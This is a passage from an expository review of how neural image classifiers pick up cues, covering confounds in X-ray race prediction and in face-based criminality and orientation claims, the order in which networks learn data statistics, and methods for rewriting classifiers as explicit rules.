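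The researchers also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine equal parts. Removing any one part and retraining gave an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for distinguishing White patients from others. They then trained on one part alone, enlarged to full size. The top row gave 0.87 to 0.88, the middle row 0.81 to 0.82, and the bottom row 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75. So no single part was necessary, and one part from the top row was nearly enough. This result counts against the feature being a single local cue, such as a metal marker in one corner.

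Some tests used the original network without retraining. Covering the regions that Grad-CAM marked as important reduced the AUC only slightly, leaving it above 0.86. Adding noise to the test images lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Because the network had not been trained on such images, these drops do not show how much information about race the noise or blur destroyed.

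Banerjee and colleagues doubted that hospital procedures were the main explanation, because the networks worked across hospitals and, in two of the collections, patients of every race had gone through the same imaging process. Later work has given more weight to how technicians take the images. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that imaging settings affect the predictions, and that reducing their influence made a diagnostic model less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews earlier results and names view position, the direction from which the X-ray beam passes through the patient, as a major contributor. View position is easy to record and put into a rule.

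If several hospitals tend to use one view more often for one group of patients, a network that learns this association from one hospital's images could also use it on images from the others. Good performance at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that the cue is anatomical.

The same review reports that Burns and colleagues found a histogram of grey levels is enough to identify race. A histogram counts the pixels at each brightness level and discards their positions, much as random shuffling does. It is a short, measurable summary, but it doesn't explain why the histograms differ. Exposure settings, the patient's position and body composition could change how many bright and dark pixels an X-ray contains.

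*RadDiff* (2026) tried to put the difference into words, using a system that compares two sets of medical images and describes how they differ. After applying the system to X-rays of White and Asian patients, *RadDiff* concluded that race prediction was accurate largely because of non-biological confounds. But a description of how two groups of images differ doesn't show which differences a network uses.

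It is also uncertain whether networks built for diagnosis rely on race. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. This shows that the network contained information about race, but doesn't establish that its diagnoses depended on it. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, later research found about as much of this information in single-disease diagnostic models as in a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that learning to diagnose added little or no reliance on race.

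### Claims about criminality in faces

In the X-ray studies, researchers tested many possible confounds and still struggled to find the cue. In some face studies, the pictures for each class came from different sources, which was an obvious confound.

A network can identify people from photographs without seeing their faces. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits taken under controlled conditions. Researchers cut a blank 20 × 20 pixel square from the corner of every photograph and trained a network to name the person from that square alone. It was right about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% by chance. The test reverses the usual procedure by keeping only a part of the picture that should be useless. If accuracy stays high, the photographs contain a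 confound, and accuracy on whole photographs doesn't show that the network recognises faces.

In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported that classifiers could distinguish convicted criminals from other Chinese men using identity photographs. The best classifier was right 89.51% of the time. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) says that the 730 photographs of criminals came from police sources and the 1,126 of non-criminals came from the internet. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been right for 61% of the photographs, so 61% is the appropriate baseline. In 2020 Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy using police mugshots and faces from five public collections.

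Bowyer and colleagues argue that these networks may have learned to recognise each picture's source. In Hashemi and Hall's data, the mugshots were all printed photographs digitised with one model of camera, while the other pictures showed live people. The mugshot files used lossless compression and the others used JPEG, which discards some detail. The mugshots had always been grey, but the researchers had converted the others from colour. Each of these differences matched the class labels perfectly. Hashemi and Hall had cropped the pictures to the face, but cropping doesn't remove compression or camera noise, which extends across the whole image. They acknowledged that the sources differed and suggested that this might have helped the networks only slightly. One of them later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to a retraction.

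To show how easily such a result can arise, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the directions of edges in 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 photographs from another face collection. It was 95.86% accurate. They also tested it on 689 photographs from a third collection, FERET, in which they expected few if any people to have criminal convictions. It labelled 63% of these photographs criminal. If it had learned a genuine sign of criminality, it should have labelled almost none of them criminal.

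They also argue that no network could solve the general problem, because the class has no stable definition. A person's face doesn't change when they decide to commit a crime or when a court convicts them, and the same act may be a crime in one state and legal in another. Mugshots are taken after an arrest, so many of the people in them may be innocent. For anyone still unconvinced, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a better experiment that compares identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. Another option is to compare similar-looking people from the same group photograph.

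Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, answered earlier critics. They conceded that treating court convictions as the truth had been a serious oversight, but denied proposing any use by the police. They calculated that, with a crime rate of 0.36%, a man whom their classifier labelled criminal would have only a 4.39% chance of being one:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.0439

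Here 0.89 is the proportion of criminals whom the classifier labels correctly and 0.07 is the proportion of non-criminals whom it labels wrongly.

Critics had suggested that the network might be using white collars and smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that they had used only the face and had controlled for clear expressions such as smiling. Their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal faces, but found them somewhat more relaxed than the criminal ones. Wu and Zhang admitted that they couldn't control for social class and expected that doing so would lower the network's accuracy. They also said they had taken steps to keep the network from using compression noise and camera differences.

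Wu and Zhang's main defence against the charge that their networks had memorised a small set of faces was that none of the classifiers could learn to separate faces labelled at random. Like Liu and He's artificial collections, this test suggests that the real labels correspond to some general pattern. It can't show that the pattern is in the faces, because a difference between police photographs and website portraits would produce the same result. Wu and Zhang report that the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while most of the others were taken for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents.

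### Claims about sexual orientation in faces

Even when the pictures come from similar sources, how people present themselves can be a confound. In 2017 Wang and Kosinski used photographs of white Americans, mainly from dating sites, to predict whether people were gay or straight. From one picture, their network reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for human judges. A classifier given only the outline of the face reached 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. They took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape, and argued that grooming was an unlikely explanation because people cannot easily change their facial outline.

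Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that the camera angle can change the apparent shape of a face. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and people may choose different angles for their self-portraits. They also pointed to glasses, make-up and facial hair. In a survey, they found that answers to eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and habits predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.70. That is close to the network's 0.71 for women, although the survey used different people and no photographs.

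Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, tested several of these explanations on 20,910 photographs from dating sites. His network reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. Sexual orientation correlated only weakly with head angle; the largest correlation was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads sideways. He then retrained the network on equal numbers of men with and without facial hair in each class, and did the same for glasses. The AUC was 0.67 both times, so neither cue was necessary for classifying men. He had too few photographs of women with glasses to run the glasses test on them.

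Leuner also ran his classifiers on three pairs of photographs that the critics had taken of themselves, with changes in angle, glasses, facial hair or make-up. Every classifier gave the same answer for both photographs in each pair. But six photographs is a small sample, and he notes that the lighting, backgrounds and clothing were similar.

His most revealing experiment reduced each photograph to a blurred grid of 5 × 5 pixels and trained a new classifier on the result. It reached an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. Calculated from AUC instead of accuracy, the share recovered is 72% for men and 81% for women, from images that contain little more than the main colours of the face and its surroundings. These colours could reflect make-up, lighting, background or the person's age. Age is a plausible confound in this sample because the median age was 24 for gay men and 26 for straight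 men.

Yet a classifier given only the positions of facial features, and no colours, did about as well as the one given blurred images, scoring 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. Those positions may vary with expression and camera angle as well as anatomy. The network given whole photographs could have used colours, positions or both, and Leuner leaves open how much of its success came from the shape of the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

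## Which statistics of their inputs do neural classifiers learn?

The filtering experiments divided the information in a picture into kinds with everyday names, such as colour, outline and fine detail. The information can also be divided by how many pixels have to be read together. Finding the mean colour requires reading only one pixel at a time, while checking whether neighbouring pixels match requires reading two together. This division applies to any numerical input, even when the information has no name, so it might cover features that people cannot describe.

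### Means, covariances and higher orders

Suppose a collection of two-pixel pictures, with each pixel either bright (1) or dark (0), is half (1, 1) and half (0, 0). Each pixel then has a mean of 0.5. The product of the two pixels is 1 in half the pictures and 0 in the rest, so it also averages 0.5. If the pixels were unrelated but had the same means, their product would average 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The *covariance* is the difference between these two averages, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. In a second collection, all four combinations of bright and dark are equally common. Each pixel still has a mean of 0.5, but the covariance is 0, so only the covariance distinguishes the two collections.

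A third-order statistic averages the product of three values, a fourth-order statistic the product of four, and so on. Statisticians call these averages *moments*. A *cumulant* is a moment minus the part that lower-order moments account for. For example, the covariance of two values is their average product minus the product of their means. A *correlation function* gives the average product for each displacement between pixels, such as how often a white pixel has another white pixel three places to its right. In a *Gaussian* distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution, and all cumulants above second order are zero.

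Two classes can have the same means and covariances and still be easy to tell apart. For example, class A could contain all triples of +1s and −1s whose product is +1, and class B all those whose product is −1.

| Class | Triples | Mean of each entry | Mean product of each pair | Mean product of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (+ + +), (+ − −), (− + −), (− − +) | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | (− − −), (− + +), (+ − +), (+ + −) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

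The classes differ only in their third-order statistic, yet the rule is simple: an input belongs to A if it has an even number of minus signs. With 20 entries the rule would have the same wording, although only a twentieth-order statistic would separate the classes. The order of a statistic therefore doesn't determine how hard a rule is to state. Covariances are only second-order, but a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so one class of such pictures has about 4.7 million distinct covariances.

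Some simple rules can also beat chance when the classes have equal means and covariances. Answering A whenever most of the signs are minus is right for six of the eight triples. This rule depends on the triple product, although it seems to use only single entries, because the majority of three signs equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Any network with a threshold can pick up higher-order statistics in the same way.

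Researchers have built similar cases to study networks. In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022), each input is a single number. One class clusters around −0.5 and 1.5 and the other around −1.5 and 0.5, with three quarters of each class in the cluster nearer zero. Both classes have a mean of 0 and the same variance, but their third moments are +0.75 and −0.75. *Understanding understanding* (2020) uses three-bit images in which every pair of bits looks independent, but the three bits together are not.

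### The order in which a network learns

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that classifiers rely on low-order statistics early in training and start using higher-order ones later. They call this the *distributional simplicity bias*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual training procedure. It adjusts the weights in small steps, one batch of examples at a time.

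They worked out the stages for a single neuron. It multiplies each of its D inputs by a weight, adds the results to get λ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / √D, and passes λ through an S-shaped function σ. The training examples belong to two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The first two inputs of each example place it in one of two rectangles, depending on its class, and the rest are noise. A straight line can separate the rectangles.

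If σ is written as a sum of powers of λ, the average change in weight i is proportional to

Σₖ E[λᵏ xᵢ (γₖ − βₖ₊₁ y)]

Here E is the average over the data, and γ and β are constants that depend on σ. Because λ is itself a sum of inputs, λᵏxᵢ multiplies k + 1 inputs together, so term k brings in statistics of order k + 1. Keeping more terms gives successive approximations to what the neuron learns:

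- With only k = 0, the weights point along the difference between the class means, m = μ₊ − μ₋.
- Adding k = 1 gives weights proportional to C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. This is *Fisher's linear discriminant*, a standard statistical classifier. If the means differ by 1 on both of two uncorrelated inputs, but the variance is 1 on one and 4 on the other, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/4, so the noisier input counts for less.
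- The k = 2 term adds nothing for these data. The k = 3 term brings in fourth-order cumulants, which turn the boundary closer to the perfect line.

When Refinetti and colleagues trained the neuron, its weights first lined up with the difference in means, then moved towards Fisher's discriminant and finally towards the perfect line. The neuron used more of the information in the data to position its boundary as training went on, but the boundary was always a straight line, so the function did not become more complicated.

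This derivation is hard to extend even to a two-layer network, so they experimented on larger networks instead. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs, and made three imitations of it, called clones. For the simplest clone, they fitted a Gaussian to each class and drew pictures from it. These pictures have the means and covariances of the real classes but no other structure. The other two clones came from image generators. One used a separate generator (a WGAN) for each class, and the other, called cifar5m, used a more realistic diffusion model. They then trained copies of a ResNet18 network from the same starting weights, one on the real photographs and one on each clone, and tested them all on real photographs.

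For about the first 50 steps, the copy trained on Gaussian pictures was as accurate as the one trained on photographs. The WGAN copy matched the photograph-trained copy for about 1,000 steps, and the cifar5m copy matched it for about 2,000. At 128 pictures a step, 50 steps is a tiny part of a training run that passed through the data 200 times. The order was the same for other types of network and for a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet. The ResNet18 result makes it less likely that the order is only an effect of random starting weights.

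The experiment tests means and covariances cleanly but ranks higher-order statistics only roughly. The two better clones do not isolate the third order or any other, because a distribution with any nonzero cumulant beyond the second has infinitely many nonzero cumulants. The experiment also compares only accuracies, which can match even when the errors differ.

### Changing the statistics a trained network sees

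The clone experiment and most of the filtering experiments train new networks on altered pictures. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on real pictures and, at many points during training, tested them on pictures with controlled statistics. They reasoned that a network that uses only low-order statistics should still classify pictures without any higher-order information, and should change its answer when a picture acquires the low-order statistics of another class.

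The deletion test used synthetic pictures that matched a class's means, or its means and covariances, and were otherwise as random as possible. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy on these pictures rose early in training and then fell. It peaked earlier and lower on pictures that matched only the means than on pictures that also matched the covariances. Early in training, some networks classified synthetic pictures whose pixels were independent of one another more accurately than real ones. By the end, accuracy on synthetic pictures was often below the chance level of 10%.

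The late decline doesn't prove that a finished network ignores means and covariances, because the synthetic pictures, like filtered ones, are unfamiliar to it.

The editing test is less open to this objection because the edited pictures keep much of their original structure. To give airplane pictures the statistics of birds, Belrose and colleagues applied a formula that changes each picture as little as possible on average while giving the whole set the means and covariances of the bird pictures. For a single pixel, the formula is

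T(x) = μ_bird + (σ_bird / σ_airplane)(x − μ_airplane)

where μ is the pixel's mean and σ here is its standard deviation. Suppose the pixel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in airplane pictures, and 140 and 10 in bird pictures. A value of 120 then becomes 150. The full version replaces the ratio with a matrix, so that it also adjusts the covariances.

A network that did not use these statistics would almost always output the original class, and would output the new one far less than 10% of the time. All the networks output the new class substantially more often than that for part of their training, and ConvNeXt did so for over 40% of the pictures after 1,024 steps. The effect disappeared later in training. Since the edit changes the output, means and covariances are decision features of the partly trained network, which the clones' accuracy curves could not show.

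Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in language models. These models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the counterpart of a low-order statistic is how often single tokens or short sequences occur. The researchers tested the Pythia models on random text that matched ordinary text only in the frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs. The models predicted this text best after roughly 64 to 256 training steps, got worse until about step 1,000, and then improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer the pattern from earlier parts of the same passage.

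### Later extensions and doubts

If networks depend on low-order statistics to get started, removing those statistics from the training data should slow their learning. Barez and colleagues consider controlled changes to training data the strongest evidence about the effects of data statistics, but note that researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost. Quirke and Belrose (2025) made such changes to small images in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. When they gave all classes the same mean, every type of network they tested learned more slowly, and making the networks wider did not help.

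Equalising the covariances as well had mixed effects. Simple networks learned even more slowly. Two modern types also learned poorly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their error dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited pictures. This seems to have happened because the edit differed for each class and left a trace of the class label in the higher-order statistics, which the networks learned to use. Two other methods avoided such traces, but on some datasets they made learning easier than it was when only the means were equalised. The link between second-order statistics and learning speed is therefore less well established than the link for means.

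One of those methods adjusted the pictures until their means and covariances contained almost no information about class, and people could still easily recognise what the pictures showed. Evidently people do not need differences in low-order statistics between classes to recognise images either.

Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separate covariances from higher-order statistics in another way. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, each with an *amplitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (the position of its crests). If a collection of pictures has the same statistics at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariances and the phases carry only higher-order information. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had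 swapped between the classes. At first the swap made little difference, so the network was using amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the unswapped ones. People depend heavily on phases. A picture with the phases of a bird and the amplitudes of a snake looks like a noisy picture of the bird. The features a network learns first may therefore be ones that people pay little attention to.

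Ricci and colleagues also proved that, in their model, a single neuron needs more than about N³ examples to learn information carried only by the phases if the N pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. In natural images, however, broad gradual patterns are much stronger than fine ones, and with such amplitudes the number of examples needed can grow almost in proportion to N. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) reports comparable results for networks that generate images. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, such a network removed noise from real photographs no better than from Gaussian pictures with the same means and covariances. In the paper's mathematical model, learning fourth-order structure takes at least about N³ examples, unless that structure is related to the pairwise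 structure, in which case about N are enough.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of which features a network ends up using. It treats learning as finding the shortest message that contains both a rule and the corrections the rule needs. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of correction per picture, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The complex rule gives the shorter message only with more than 3,000 pictures. In tests on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple to complex features in the same way as the best compressors as the amount of training data grew. On this account, a network trained on a small medical collection might rely on a crude cue that it would have abandoned with more data.

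Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, rather than the lowest-order statistics, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be easy to express in low-order statistics. If so, the learning sequence seen with photographs need not hold for data whose common patterns are of high order.

### The argument of Batterman and Woodward

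Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, use this research to argue that the structure of pictures explains why deep neural networks classify new ones successfully, even though the networks have enough adjustable weights to memorise their training examples. In pictures, brightness changes gradually within an object and abruptly at its edges, and this holds at many scales. They compare the networks' task with a method from physics and materials science that predicts a material's bulk properties from correlations in its small-scale structure. As evidence, they mention that networks do less well on tables of data, which lack this structure.

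Their central claim is that image classifiers must find correlations above second order, because means and covariances are not enough to determine an image's class. To show that higher orders can do better, they worked with Stephan Wojtowytsch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 × 28 pixels. They made every pixel x either white (1) or black (0) and calculated, for each digit,

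P₂(s) = average of xₚ · xₚ₊ₛ

P₃(s) = average of xₚ · xₚ₊ₛ · xₚ₊ₖ

P₂(s) is the probability that a pixel and the one at displacement s from it are both white. P₃(s) also requires a third white pixel at a fixed displacement k, which is (4, 8) in the published plots. Both are averaged over all positions p and all images of the digit. Each plot shows the probability for every s as a shade. The two-pixel plots look fairly similar across digits, while the three-pixel plots differ more clearly, for instance between fours and sevens. Batterman and Woodward take this as evidence that higher-order correlations are sufficient to distinguish the digits.

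The plots are weaker evidence than that, because they compare averages over whole classes, while a classifier has to sort individual images. Suppose one of these probabilities averages 0.10 for sevens and 0.12 for fours, but single sevens are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 and single fours from 0.07 to 0.17. The averages differ, yet no cut-off does better than 0.11, which sorts only 60% of the images correctly. Batterman and Woodward report neither the spread nor the accuracy of a classifier that uses P₃. Calculating P₃ for each image and using it to sort new digits would show how well it separates the classes.

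The two-pixel plots also don't show that covariances are insufficient. P₂ averages over all positions, so it is the same for a stroke on the left of the image as for that stroke on the right. A full table of covariances records which two pixels are involved. Belrose and colleagues generated random digits using only the means and covariances of each MNIST class, and the digits were clearly recognisable. House numbers made in the same way were less recognisable, and CIFAR-10 pictures looked nothing like their classes. So the claim that classifiers need higher-order statistics is more convincing for photographs than for the digits in the plots.

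Batterman and Woodward treat whether networks actually use such correlations as a separate question. They rely on Refinetti and colleagues for the answer and call the clone results somewhat preliminary. The editing test is further evidence that they do, since a fully trained network no longer classifies by the means and covariances when they conflict with the rest of the picture. Together, these experiments make it likely that trained image classifiers use higher-order information, regardless of what the plots show.

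### From a statistic to a rule

Batterman and Woodward allow that the correlations may be so complex that they have "no direct translation" into human categories, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether this is so. They do not claim to have made classifiers understandable.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible correlations. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 means, 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of pixels, and 784 × 783 × 782 / 6, or about 80 million, triples. A person could not practically go through all the triples. A program can measure any of these correlations, but a network may combine a vast number of weak ones.

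A classifier's inputs can have a huge number of statistics and the difference between classes can still have a short description. Suppose that 784 entries are each +1 or −1 at random, and that the product of three of them always gives the class. A program could multiply each of the 80 million triple products by the class label and average the results over 1,000 examples. The right triple would average exactly 1, while the others would stay within about 0.2 of zero. The researcher could then write down the rule that the class is +1 if an even number of those three entries are −1, and −1 otherwise. This analysis of input statistics yields a rule a person can apply because the classes differ in only one statistic.

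Photographs are unlikely to be so convenient. An object can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size, so no particular three pixels identify it. Some groups of pixels correspond to things people can name, such as three white pixels at a right angle, which suggest a corner, but a person has to recognise the pattern and supply the word. The analysis usually shows what kind of information a network uses. For example, if a network relies on correlations above second order, mean colour cannot be the whole explanation, but even a small grey image has about 80 million triples of pixels that the network could be using, as well as larger groups.

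The clone experiments give some reason to think that only part of this information matters. The WGAN and cifar5m images probably differ in their third-order statistics, so the performance of networks trained on them should have diverged soon after the networks began using more than means and covariances. Instead, it stayed similar for much longer. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that networks at that stage use only some of the higher-order information, perhaps a few patterns that summarise many correlations at once. They did not identify these patterns, and the rule cannot be written without them.

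## Can a classifier be rewritten as explicit rules?

Researchers can start from the trained classifier and look for an explicit rule that gives the same answers, instead of searching the inputs for statistics that the network might use. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model trained to imitate a classifier, and its fidelity is how well it does so.

### Copying the answers with a decision tree

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests that ends in a class. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from 1996, is an early method for turning a network into such a tree. It works as follows:

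1. Collect some inputs and label them with the network's answers instead of the true classes.
2. Choose the test that best separates the answers, and split the inputs by it.
3. If a branch has too few inputs left, invent new ones that pass the same tests, and let the network label them.
4. Keep extending the branch where fidelity seems likely to improve most, until the tree reaches a size limit.

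Ordinary tree learning runs short of examples after a few splits. TREPAN avoids this by having the network label more inputs. It can also use tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which can make a tree much shorter. For the earlier classifier that takes a majority vote over 25 independent cues, each right 60% of the time, the whole rule becomes "answer A if at least 13 of the 25 cues point to A". A tree that checks one cue at a time needs a separate path for every way the count can reach 13. The table shows how well shorter trees do when they take a majority vote over only some of the cues.

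| Cues in the tree | End points | Fidelity to the 25-cue vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 20 | 72% |
| 15 | 12,870 | 85% |
| 25 | 10,400,600 | 100% |

Gaining the last 15 points of fidelity makes the rule about 800 times longer. The trade-off between length and fidelity therefore depends heavily on which kinds of test the rule may contain.

Whether a tree is readable also depends on its inputs. It can be readable if it tests named columns, such as a patient's age, but not if it tests single pixels. Later surrogates often approximate the network on a narrower range of inputs. LIME, which Sawant and Krejčí describe, makes small changes to one input and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on the changed versions. A good fit there is little evidence of how the network treats the rest of the class.

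### Fitting a formula to the network's gradients

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits the data. A program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and sine into formulas, keeps those that fit best, and alters them to produce new candidates.

Classifiers pose a difficulty, because different scores can lead to the same decisions. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, writes the network as

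F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

Here g is the quantity the decision is based on, φ is a function that transforms g without losing any information, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A formula for g could be exactly right and still not match the network's scores, because φ is unknown.

Wetzel solves this by matching gradients. Without the sigmoid, the network computes f = φ(g), and its gradient is ∇f = φ′(g)∇g. At any one input, φ′(g) is a single number, so it scales ∇g but keeps it along the same line. Suppose g = x₁² + 2x₂² and the network computes g³. At the point (1, 1), the gradient of g is (2, 4) and that of g³ is (54, 108), which is 27 times as long and points the same way.

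The procedure therefore removes the sigmoid from a trained network, discards inputs about which the network is almost certain, and scales the network's gradient at each remaining input to length 1. A genetic algorithm then evolves formulas, each with up to 30 elements, to have gradients that point in the same directions as the network's. The user chooses from the resulting list of formulas, which range from short and rough to long and accurate.

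Wetzel tried this on six artificial problems with known formulas of two to six variables. By his count, the method recovered the exact form in four cases and a good approximation in two. In the six-variable problem, the true rule compares the ratio x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] with 1, and the method found a subtraction instead of the division. With the right threshold, both formulas give the same classes, because a ratio equals 1 exactly when its numerator and denominator are equal.

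All six problems had a short answer that Wetzel could check the results against. A photograph classifier has thousands of pixels as its variables, with no short answer to find or check against. The search would be more promising with a few measured properties as variables, such as the widths of blood vessels in a retinal photograph.

### Writing rules over internal units

The last layers of a network contain far fewer variables than the input image. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) keeps an image network up to its last convolutional layer and replaces everything after it with rules. Each unit in that layer is a channel, one of the coarse grids that Grad-CAM also uses.

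NeSyFOLD first reduces each grid to one number, its overall strength, and calls the unit "on" if the strength exceeds a threshold:

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

Each unit's threshold is calculated from the mean and standard deviation of its strength across the training pictures. For example, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 give a threshold of 9.5. Each picture then becomes a row of ones and zeros showing which units exceed their thresholds. A rule-learning program builds each rule by adding conditions that cover many pictures of one class and few others. If a rule still covers the wrong pictures, the program learns an exception in the same way, and exceptions can have their own exceptions.

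One of the raw rules assigns a picture to class 2 if unit 54 is on, unit 3 is off and exception 1 does not apply. The logic is easy to follow, but a person looking at a picture can't apply the rule without knowing what turns on unit 54. After the units are labelled, the same rule assigns a picture to "bathroom" if it has a bathtub, it has no bed and the exception does not apply.

Padalkar and colleagues tested the rules on photographs of rooms and on traffic signs. The shares recovered below are calculated from their accuracies as if all classes were equally common, which is only a rough assumption for the signs.

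| Classes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Share recovered | Fidelity | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 0.89 | 93% | 28 |
| The same and kitchen | 94% | 84% | 0.84 | 85% | 49 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 0.68 | 67% | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 0.53 | 46% | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 0.76 | 75% | 418 |

As rooms are added, the rules get longer or stay the same, and their fidelity falls. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the drop to reducing each unit to on or off, which loses more information when more units matter. They think the signs do better than the ten rooms because signs have clear edges.

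Longer rules are not always more faithful. On the three-room task, the earlier *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) used 118 conditions and reached 82% fidelity, while NeSyFOLD used 49 and reached 85%. Retraining the network so that only a few units respond strongly to each class cut the conditions to 16, with 87% fidelity. But those 16 conditions describe the retrained network, so they don't explain the original one.

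### How the units get their names

To name a unit, NeSyFOLD finds the ten pictures that activate it most and keeps only the regions where the unit is active. People have already outlined and named the objects in these pictures. The program calculates how much of the active region each kind of object fills, adds up the results over the ten pictures, and scales the totals to sum to 1. The label includes every kind of object that scores within a set margin of the top score. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets1 door1". The next unit that responds to cabinets becomes "cabinets2".

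The labels can fail in several ways. The ten pictures that activate a unit most strongly may not resemble those that barely turn it on, yet the rule treats them all alike. The program can choose labels only from the objects that people outlined, so it might call a unit that responds to shiny surfaces "bathtub". The units "cabinets1" and "cabinets2" may turn on for different pictures, but a reader can't tell how they differ. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, which Sawant and Krejčí call a major obstacle to interpretation and which sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

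Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels on test pictures that the rules had classified correctly, counting a label as right if at least one of the things it named was visible in the unit's active region. Labels that named more things therefore scored better, even though they were less specific. To show that a feature can be put into words, the researchers would need evidence that people given only the label can predict whether the unit is on.

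### Rules with guarantees, and a replication

Some methods aim for rules that cover fewer inputs but are almost always correct. A rule's *precision* is the proportion of inputs meeting its conditions that have the predicted property, and its *recall* is the proportion of inputs with that property that meet its conditions.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) trains a decision tree on the activity of one layer and keeps only the paths on which every training example has the same outcome. Each path is a rule, which *Prophecy* gives to a solver, a program that searches a region of inputs for one that meets the rule's conditions but leads the network to a different outcome. If the solver proves that the region contains no such input, the rule always agrees with the network there. If it finds one or runs out of time, *Prophecy* narrows the region and tries again.

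The examples come from the MNIST digits. A rule for the digit 2 has 15 on-or-off conditions and a precision of 95%, but a recall of only 18%. A rule for 5 has 12 conditions, perfect precision on the test digits and a recall of 78%. However, the layer used in the rule for 5 has ten units, apparently one for each digit, and most of the conditions require the unit for 5 to be high and the others not too high. This is nearly the same as saying that the network classifies an image as a 5 when its score for 5 is high.

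*Feature-guided analysis* uses similar trees to find which internal activity accompanies a feature people have already named, such as a shadow on a runway. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the original results. The original study's runway pictures belonged to Boeing and its code was not public, so the team rewrote the program and used other data.

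| Task | Study | Conditions per rule | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runway pictures | Original | 3.5 | 77% | 62% |
| Road scenes | Original | 18.1 | 74% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits | Replication | 23.4 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma tissue | Replication | 14.0 | 99.4% | 46% |

Precision was much higher in the replication, but the tasks were not equally hard. One runway rule was based on five training pictures and was never right on new ones. For the tissue images, Formica and colleagues kept only the patches that an existing network classified with a score above 95%, which removed the doubtful cases.

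Recall varied widely between networks. It averaged 60%, 76% and 82% for the three networks that classified digits. Training the same type of network on different parts of the data changed average recall by up to 10 points for digits and 23 points for tissue. Rules written for one network may therefore miss many more cases when applied to another network for the same task.

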